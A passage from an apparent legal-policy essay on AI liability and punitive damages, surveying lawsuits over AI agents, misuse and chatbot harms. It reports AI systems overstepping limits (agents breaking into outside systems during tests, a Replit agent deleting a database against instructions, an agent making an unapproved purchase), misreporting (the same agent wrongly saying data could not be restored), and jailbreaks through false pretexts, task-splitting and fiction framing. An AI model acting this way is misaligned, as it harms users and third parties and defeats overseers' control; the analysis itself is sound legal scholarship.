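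LASST's suit could still help a later plaintiff. LASST argues that OpenAI violated section 502 through its agents, and Constantin quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". If the court accepts that a developer can knowingly break into a computer through an agent it was not watching, Hugging Face would have a clear way to seek compensation and a better chance of punitive damages. If the court rejects that argument, section 502, the most promising statute for AI break-ins, will cover very few of them.

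California's penalties are modest compared with the risk the state describes. At $2,500 per violation, 80 escapes would cost OpenAI $200,000 if the court counted each as one violation. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, and a court might count those violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total much larger. The order for OpenAI to surrender its gains could be worth more, but the state would have to show what the company earned by testing carelessly.

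The suit by the four advocacy groups comes closest to Weil's concern. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to prospective investors in November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. That is close to a developer's own definition of uninsurable risk. A plaintiff with a compensable injury could use the statement to show that Anthropic's management understood this risk, although the groups themselves ask only for an injunction.

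### Escapes at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI has a point about the other laboratories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies even before most of this year's disclosures.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt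 to hide what they were doing.

These cases are weaker than Hugging Face's on most of the conditions. The tie to catastrophe is looser when a model believes it is in a simulation than when it knows it is attacking a stranger, though a model that ignores signs that its situation is real could do great harm in other settings. The human failure was a configuration mistake, which is ordinary negligence. Anthropic used the word "recklessly" to describe the models, and a model's recklessness does not count as the company's. The malicious package might have produced more plaintiffs than the other incidents, since anyone who installed it could have suffered a loss, but no such claim appears to be public.

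Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, and the *Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In other incidents, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Claude got past a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data. The suit by the four advocacy groups seems to be the only one that names Anthropic, Meta or Google over such escapes.

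Weil's proposal requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes, and these disclosures suggest that small escapes are common. It also requires each victim to have a reason to sue, but most of these victims lost little beyond staff time. A company that sues must reveal how its security failed, and many of these companies buy services from the developer they would be suing. The victims whose injuries are most closely tied to catastrophic risk are therefore the least likely to sue.

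### Agents that harm their own customers

Agents also do damage while working for paying customers. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported online that a coding agent had deleted his live database while he was using it to build an app, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent belonged to Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. The deletion wiped records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent had earlier created fake users, and after the deletion it wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and offered him a refund.

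Agents have also spent money without permission. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen and had them delivered for about $31 without checking with him, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases.

No court appears to have issued a judgment over a mishap of this kind, mainly because customers' contracts limit what they can recover. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for instance, cap its liability at $100 or the fees of the past twelve months, whichever is greater. A customer on a $200-a-month plan who lost $300,000 worth of data could recover at most $2,400, probably through arbitration. Few lawyers would take the case, and most companies would rather refund the customer than argue.

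The customer could sue in tort to try to avoid the liability cap, and would have to do so to claim punitive damages, because California's statute allows them only for breach of "an obligation not arising from contract". But the economic loss rule would usually block a negligence claim, and a computer-crime claim would be difficult because the customer gave the agent its access. Wilful misconduct would defeat the cap, but it is hard to show when the company tried to make its agent ask permission first.

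Customers often buy an agent that one company built on another company's model. They may have no contract with the model's developer, in which case no liability cap or arbitration clause would limit their claim against it, but the economic loss rule still applies. The developer would also blame the company that built the agent and decided what it could access.

Some of these mishaps resemble Weil's clinical trial more than their size suggests. Lemkin's agent disobeyed a direct instruction and misinformed him about the result, and fixing those faults would also make the developer's more powerful agents safer. Lemkin lost almost nothing in the end because he restored the data. Hanson's M covers such cases by making a company owe something even when the harm is tiny. With M at $1 million and F at 3, Replit would have owed $3 million solely because its system acted as an agent, and $9 million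 if a jury found that deception had also helped cause the loss. A legislature that adopted the formula would also have to override the terms of service, or customers like Lemkin would still get only a refund.

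## People who use AI to harm others

In a misuse case, unlike the OpenAI and Replit incidents, someone wants to hurt another person and gets help from an AI system. Attackers are often dead, in prison or unable to pay, so victims sue the company that built the system instead. Weil's proposal could matter a great deal here because some of the worst catastrophes feared from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, could also start with a person who meant harm.

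### When a criminal comes between the developer and the victim

The plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury even though someone else chose to do the harm. The developer will argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. It may add that the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere, so the developer's model made no difference.

Under settled American law, a criminal's choice does not break the chain of causation if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries cannot put all the blame on the burglar. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help plan attacks has plainly foreseen that people will ask for such help. The same reasoning covers a developer with no such safeguards, because courts also consider what it should have foreseen.

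In California, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's violence, even if they foresee it. The state supreme court restated the exceptions in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), which apply when the defendant increased the danger or has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. The best-known example of such a relationship is in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), where the court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A plaintiff who complains that a company kept quiet about a dangerous user therefore needs to show that the company had a relationship similar to a therapist's. If the chatbot helped plan the attack, the plaintiff can argue that the company increased the danger.

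A developer's argument that the user could have found help elsewhere is weaker the more the model added. In January 2025 a soldier set off explosives in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already public on the internet. If a search engine would have produced the same answer in a minute, a jury could reasonably find that ChatGPT made no difference. The argument is much weaker if a model writes working attack software for someone who cannot program, and it is weakest for the most capable models, which also pose the most catastrophic risk.

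Developers have also tried to use Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, as a defence. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, and Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots.

The kinds of misuse below run from the closest tie to catastrophe to the loosest.

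| Misuse | Precautions against the injury | Would they also make mass harm less likely? | Damages suits against a model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Refusals, restricted release | Yes | None known |
| Cyberattacks | Refusals, account monitoring, restricted release | Often | None known |
| Shootings and bombings | Account monitoring, reports to police | Somewhat | About 40 over two shootings |
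| Sexual deepfakes and fraud | Image filters, identity checks | Hardly | Some over deepfakes |

### Biological and chemical weapons

There appear to be no public reports of injuries from a biological or chemical weapon made with an AI model's help, but developers treat the danger as real. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. After that, a developer could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

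These cases are closely tied to catastrophe because a filter that stops somebody from poisoning a neighbour would also stop somebody from starting a pandemic. But few people may be injured in the smaller cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993. People nearby complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the cult had used a vaccine strain. Its attacks with the nerve gas sarin were deadlier, killing eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway nine months later.

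Weil's proposal depends on near misses like Matsumoto, where victims could sue before the larger attack. Chemical weapons seem likelier than biological ones to produce such a case. A chemical attack would probably fall far short of the trillion-dollar catastrophes in his examples, but developers often rely on similar safeguards against both kinds of weapon, so a small poisoning could reveal a gap that someone making a pathogen might also use. Such a poisoning, if it ever happened, would give a plaintiff about the strongest possible misuse case.

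### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks carried out with AI already have victims. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state attacked about thirty targets and got into a few. The attackers told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the job into pieces that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

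None of these victims appears to have sued Anthropic. Anthropic did not publish their names, and victims cannot tell from the stolen files which model wrote the code that stole them. A victim who did find out would have lost mostly money, so the economic loss rule would usually block a negligence claim. Section 502 would fit even worse than it does for Hugging Face, because an outside criminal directed the attack. People whose records leak usually sue the organisation that held the records.

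How closely a case is tied to catastrophe depends on what the model contributed. If it only polished the wording of a ransom note, a better filter would do little to protect a power grid. If it found the way in and wrote the attack code, a better filter might stop both that attack and one on a power grid. Restricting a model's release can also reduce both risks. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that a new model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially gave that model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. Account monitoring is less dependable against the worst attackers, since a government can open new accounts more easily than a petty criminal can.

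### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

Most of the misuse suits for damages concern shootings. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for content about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company banned the account without reporting her. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

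The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty people who were at the school also sued on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued later that month, after OpenAI refused to give it the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). All the suits are in California. The private plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

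The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a "credible threat" to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the September complaints, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but do not yet have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations did not influence it.

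The dispute matters because a decision by Lehane or Altman would probably satisfy California's managing-agent rule, while a decision by an investigator would not. Kwon's denial leaves room for a different argument, since he also said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. To make that argument, the plaintiffs would need to show what he or another senior person knew about this user.

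OpenAI argues that it had no duty to tell the police and that a chatbot's developer does not have a therapist's special duty to warn. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are evidence of care, but a plaintiff could also use them against OpenAI. If many came after the ban, OpenAI's systems kept detecting dangerous requests while nobody checked who was making them.

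ChatGPT may also have helped her. *Mother Jones* reported that it had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had advised her on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI increased the danger, without needing to compare it to a therapist. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the chats, except for passages with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. Those sealed passages matter most for linking the case to catastrophe, because a fictional story that got a chatbot to explain explosives might also have got it to explain a nerve agent.

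The plaintiffs must also show that a report would have prevented the shooting. According to the RCMP, officers had previously seized guns from the family's home and later returned them, so the police already knew something of the danger. OpenAI can also point out that when ChatGPT's replies became more cautious in late 2025, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new version and would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Refusals by one company may send a user to another. A report to the police remains useful even if the person switches AI tools, so it may be the better precaution against a would-be mass killer as well.

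OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, and no ruling appears to be public as of early December 2026. One of its arguments is that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Moving the cases there would almost rule out catastrophe-scaled damages. In *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), a leading Canadian case, the Supreme Court of Canada restored a C$1 million punitive award and held that such awards should be no larger than their purpose requires.

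### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that prosecutors believe ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on which gun and ammunition to use, and on where and when he could shoot the most people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued in May 2026. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

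Joshi alleges in her suit that OpenAI's conduct showed "a conscious disregard or indifference" to her husband's life, wording that could support a claim for punitive damages. Reporters have reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, the last sent minutes before the shooting, according to News From The States. But no internal warning about Ikner like the one about Van Rootselaar appears to be public, so the plaintiffs have a stronger argument that the chatbot helped him than that anyone at OpenAI ignored a warning.

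OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

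Two older cases favour opposite sides. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for hired killers despite its free-speech defence. But the publisher had admitted, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not admit that. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack merely by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. OpenAI looks less like a passive host because ChatGPT wrote replies to one person's questions, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the company knowingly gave substantial help.

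Even a complete victory in Florida would not produce the damages Weil wants. State law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. It raises the cap for some profit-driven misconduct and removes it only if the defendant specifically intended to harm the victim.

States have also sued. Florida's June 2026 suit alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the university shooting. Eight more state attorneys general sued in October, and their examples of harm include assistance with violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These suits mainly accuse OpenAI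 of misleading the public about safety, so they barely address how a particular failure is tied to a larger danger.

A gunman's attack is connected to an uninsurable catastrophe by how the company handles warnings. The attack is not a small version of the catastrophe, because a better-informed gunman still has only guns. But if the same people decide whether to report a gunman and whether to report someone trying to grow anthrax, fixing that process would reduce both dangers.

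### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women and, in some cases, children so that they appeared undressed. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI that month, saying that Grok had made such images of her. Plaintiffs like her may find malice easier to prove than most plaintiffs would, because the company offered the image tool as a feature and its leaders could see the results on their own network.

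Fraud can cost far more. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfake versions of his colleagues. Victims of such schemes have trouble identifying which AI tool was used, and even when they can, the economic loss rule makes it harder to recover damages.

Blocking sexual images of real people would do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and identity checks for voice cloning would do little more. A case might come closer to justifying catastrophe-scaled damages if an AI agent ran a large scam by itself, since monitoring that caught the agent might also catch one doing something worse. Otherwise these injuries fall below any sensible threshold for such damages, and their victims should recover ordinary damages, including ordinary punitive damages where the company behaved badly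 enough.

### A flagged gunman and a hospital without its network

Two hypothetical cases show where such a line might fall. In the first, a developer flags a user who describes plans to shoot people, bans the account, and tells nobody. The user then shoots three people. In the second, a criminal tricks a model into writing software that shuts down a hospital's network. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to a hospital an hour further away, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

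Suppose N, the developer's expected uninsurable harm, is $2 billion. Biological and chemical weapons account for $600 million of it, cyberattacks for $500 million, and systems that escape human control for $900 million. In each case in the table, a precaution would have halved the chance of the plaintiff's injury. I assume that it would also have halved any larger risk from the same fault, and that the cutoff is an elasticity of 0.5.

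| What the evidence shows | Uninsurable risk removed | Elasticity, counting all of N | Elasticity, counting misuse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman: the developer mishandled only gun threats | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gunman: it also failed to report people seeking biological or chemical weapons | $300 million | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Hospital: the trick worked only for hacking | $250 million | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Hospital: the trick also worked for biological and chemical weapons | $550 million | 0.55 | 1.00 |

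In the last row, $550 million is 27.5% of N, and dividing that by the 50% fall in the injury gives 0.55. The final column uses the $1.1 billion of misuse risk instead of N. That is probably the better method, provided the award is also based on the $1.1 billion. If the risk of losing control were $9 billion instead of $900 million, the last case would score only 0.11 under the method that counts all of N. The developer would escape these damages for a dangerous safeguard failure because it was running a larger risk of another kind.

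To decide which side of the line the hospital case falls on, experts would repeat the attacker's trick on the same version of the model, asking about nerve agents and pathogens instead of hospital software. The court would need to order the developer to preserve that version and keep the results secret. The experts would also assess what the model added. If the attacker could have bought equivalent software from other criminals, the case would fall below the line, and the plaintiff might also lose on causation.

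Whether the gunman's victims could claim catastrophe-scaled damages depends on the developer's records of other users. A plaintiff would ask for every account the developer had flagged over weapons in the previous year, which users it reported, and who made each decision. A history of banning would-be poisoners without telling anyone would qualify the case for such damages if the court counted only misuse. If the developer had separate specialists for biological threats who reported them promptly, the gunman's victims would have no claim to such damages, however badly the company had treated them.

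Malice tends to be easier to prove in the gunman case, though that case has the weaker link to catastrophe. Someone at the company read the gunman's messages and decided to do nothing more, so the victims can point to a specific decision and perhaps to the person who made it. In the hospital case, the developer may never have noticed the attacker. The patient would need to show that a senior manager already knew the safeguards could fail this way and kept the model on sale without fixing the problem. The manager might have known, for example, from an outside tester's report that the same trick defeated all the safeguards.

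The patient also has to prove that the delay caused the injury. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after a ransomware attack forced Düsseldorf's university hospital to turn her ambulance away. Prosecutors dropped their homicide inquiry because they could not show that the delay had killed her. A civil plaintiff in America needs less proof than a prosecutor, but causation would still be much harder to prove than it is for a gunshot wound.

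## Chatbots linked to suicide and delusion

The largest group of AI injury suits involves people who became delusional or died after long conversations with a chatbot. These suits are also the most likely to reach a jury, because the injuries are severe, the plaintiffs know which company made the chatbot, and the logs show what it wrote. If an American jury awards punitive damages against an AI developer in the next few years, it will probably be in a case like these, so in practice their connection to catastrophic risk matters more than that of any other group.

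### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it and had let it hold sexual conversations with her son. She asked for compensation, punitive damages and changes to the app.

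Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), which covers a later case, notes that a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. The judge declined, at that early stage, to accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, stresses the same distinction between design and content, and later plaintiffs have built their claims around it.

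In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's, before a jury heard her case (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms do not appear to be public.

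Garcia's case would have been a poor fit for Weil's proposal even if she had won. A companion app for teenagers adds very little to the risk of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so the jury would have had almost no uninsurable harm to count toward punitive damages.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims: defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, plus unfair competition, wrongful death and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate. The family wants a jury trial, unspecified damages and an order requiring safeguards for minors. They also seek punitive damages, which the estate's claim makes possible.

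According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. It scored a photograph of his preparations, which he sent in his last hours, at 0% for self-harm.

That amended version, from October 2025, made a more serious accusation. In a *News Alert* (2025), the family's side announced evidence that OpenAI had twice removed safeguards against suicide to keep users engaged. According to TIME (2025), the lawyers said the case was now about intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages.

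OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It answered in November 2025 that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help (Carrier Management, 2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

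No trial date appears to be public as of early December 2026. In February a judge paused the case and joined it to others.

### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California can assign similar suits from different counties to one judge, who then rules once on the questions they share. In Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy did this for 12 suits against OpenAI, now called Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the move, but the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of a murdered woman, opposed it. Both had reason to fear delay, since the order paused every case until a new judge took over.

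The plaintiffs who asked for coordination shared the core allegations that OpenAI had sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and that the chatbot's memory, flattery and imitation of human empathy fostered psychological dependency.

The California ChatGPT litigation has grown quickly. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* counted 19 suits. In July plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now a defendant too. In October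 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to join the proceeding.

Some plaintiffs survived and are suing over their own injuries. They have a simpler route to punitive damages than bereaved families because they do not need an estate's claim. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that ChatGPT drew him into delusions and that he lost money and his reputation as a result. Jacob Irwin came to believe he had a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, according to a second *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) from the same group. Irwin's hospital stays are a more conventional injury than Brooks's distress and financial loss.

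### Killings and stalking by deluded users

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly endorsed his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both estates seek damages for wrongful death.

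OpenAI asked the federal judge to wait for the state case. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026). Two juries could therefore consider the same conversations, one in a suit on behalf of the woman who died and the other in a suit on behalf of the man who killed her.

Adams's estate has the stronger position because she was not the user, so OpenAI cannot argue that she broke its terms or misled its filters. The woman suing as Doe over her former boyfriend's stalking is in a similar position. According to Bloomberg Government, she says he used GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on at the time, to write fake clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. She seeks punitive damages. Both women are third parties of the kind Weil has in mind.

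### The state attorneys general

Florida's June 2026 suit over the shootings also alleges that ChatGPT drove users to suicide. Stan reported that the penalties could run into billions of dollars. Florida's consumer-protection law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a court would have to count at least 100,000 violations to reach $1 billion.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate but partly identical suits, which emphasise OpenAI's assurances to parents. Bernard and Hendrix list examples including encouragement of suicide and paranoia, bad medical advice, and the collection of children's data. In the same complaints, the states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little testing, and they cite the Hugging Face attack. Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

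State consumer-protection suits usually lead to penalties, refunds and court orders, and no state appears to have asked for anything like catastrophe-scaled damages. But the October suits combine escaped agents and harm to children in one complaint and attribute both to one company's habits. The private plaintiffs need to show a similar connection to collect the damages Weil proposes.

### Precautions for a distressed user

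The first argument against such a connection is that the safeguards the plaintiffs want would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines wanted OpenAI to add age checks and parental controls and to automatically end any conversation about suicide methods. These measures might have protected Adam, but they would not keep an AI agent inside a test environment or stop an adult from getting help with a nerve agent, so the elasticity is close to zero.

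Some of the Raines' best evidence weakens the tie further. They point out that ChatGPT refused to reproduce song lyrics or explain how to make poison, and they allege that OpenAI chose not to use the same controls for suicide. If so, a jury could more easily find malice, because the company had a safeguard and chose not to use it. But it would also mean that the controls on dangerous substances were separate and still in place. The family also alleges that OpenAI deliberately relaxed its rules on suicide, but that would have left its rules on weapons unchanged.

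A plaintiff might do better with a technical fault that OpenAI has acknowledged. On the day the Raines sued, the company said its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Adam's exchanges with ChatGPT eventually exceeded 650 messages a day. If several hundred messages also weaken a model's refusal to discuss pathogens, fixing the fault would reduce both the suicide risk and the pathogen risk. Experts could test this by holding equally long conversations about weapons with a preserved copy of the model.

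Flattery is a less promising link, since the experiments on narrow and broad misbehaviour found only a faint connection between it and dangerous conduct. The plaintiffs have focused mostly on how OpenAI tested the model.

### The allegation of a single week

The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. They say this squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that he personally overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team working on catastrophic risks, left within days and complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

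The same story appears in suit after suit, including Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over another suicide, and its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The repetition adds no evidence, because the plaintiffs all rely on the same press reports and remarks by former staff. OpenAI has denied cutting corners, and in its answer to the Raines it said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on mental health. No court has yet weighed the evidence.

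If the allegation is true, it supports an argument for catastrophe-scaled damages. The same rushed testing may miss a model's tendency to encourage suicide, its ability to design pathogens and its tendency to deceive the people overseeing it. Adam's death would then have resulted from a practice that also raised the risk of catastrophe. Similarly, investigators traced many faults at the Texas City refinery partly to budget cuts.

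### What the hurried tests were for

In its July 2024 report on the hurried launch, the *Washington Post* described pressure on the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had adopted seven months earlier to check new models for catastrophic dangers. The framework covered models' abilities to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, persuade people, and act autonomously. The *Post*'s account is consistent with the Raines' complaint, which attributes the admission that testing was "squeezed" to the team that evaluates catastrophic risks.

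The hurried tests did concern the dangers that interest Weil, but they had little to do with Adam. A test of whether GPT-4o can help a biologist grow a virus would not have revealed how it treats a lonely teenager over seven months. The Raines must show that the missing tests would probably have led OpenAI to do something that saved him, and more time on the hurried tests probably would not have led to that.

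The safety staff's request for more red teaming gives the family a better basis, because red teamers are free to try anything. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report published in August 2024, described early testers using affectionate language towards the model and listed emotional reliance as a subject for further study, so testers had noticed the hazard. With another three months, a red teamer might have simulated a long relationship between the model and a troubled user.

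But more time for testing would not have been enough on its own. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. It later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery before release. It had shipped the update because its other measurements looked good, and running those for longer would have given the same result.

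The catastrophic-risk test results were reassuring. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and just inside the medium range for persuasion. The model solved 19% of hacking puzzles set for high-school students and 1% of those set for professionals. It failed all 100 attempts at tasks that involved surviving and copying itself without human help. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and hurried testers can underestimate what a model can do. Still, outside testers continued examining GPT-4o until late June, six weeks after the launch, and nothing in its later public record suggests that they missed a catastrophic ability.

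Weil would have the jury estimate the risk from what OpenAI knew or should have known at launch. Proper testing would have shown that the risk was small. Suppose the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe from GPT-4o was one in 100,000, with average harm of $1 trillion. N, the expected uninsurable harm, is then $10 million. If the model contributed to 50 deaths, at $10 million each, the payable harm is $500 million, and the formula would add an average of $200,000 to each family's $10 million. An ordinary punitive award for malice could easily be a hundred times larger than that addition.

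### A habit of hurrying and a flaw in the model

The argument from shortened testing is stronger for later models, which can do much more damage. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing of new models to days, and that testers of the older GPT-4 had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. If OpenAI restarted its hacking tests quickly in July 2026 out of the same impatience, it was taking a far greater risk than it took with GPT-4o.

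Weil's formula cannot include that risk in a suit about GPT-4o. N covers the harm expected from the conduct that injured the plaintiff, which here is the release of one model. A developer may habitually rush its releases, but each release has its own N. The constitutional bar on punishing conduct that did not harm the plaintiff also supports excluding the risk. The formula could cover the risk from a flaw in GPT-4o itself. If the model's safeguards weakened in long conversations, the weakness that left Adam unprotected was also present for anyone asking it about pathogens, and both risks came from the same release.

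Within a single release, a corporate practice could still count in principle, because the formula depends on how much a precaution would have reduced each harm, and finishing the tests is a precaution. The invented figures below show what happens when a court tries to apply the formula.

| Precaution | Fall in the risk of the plaintiff's death | Fall in uninsurable risk | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
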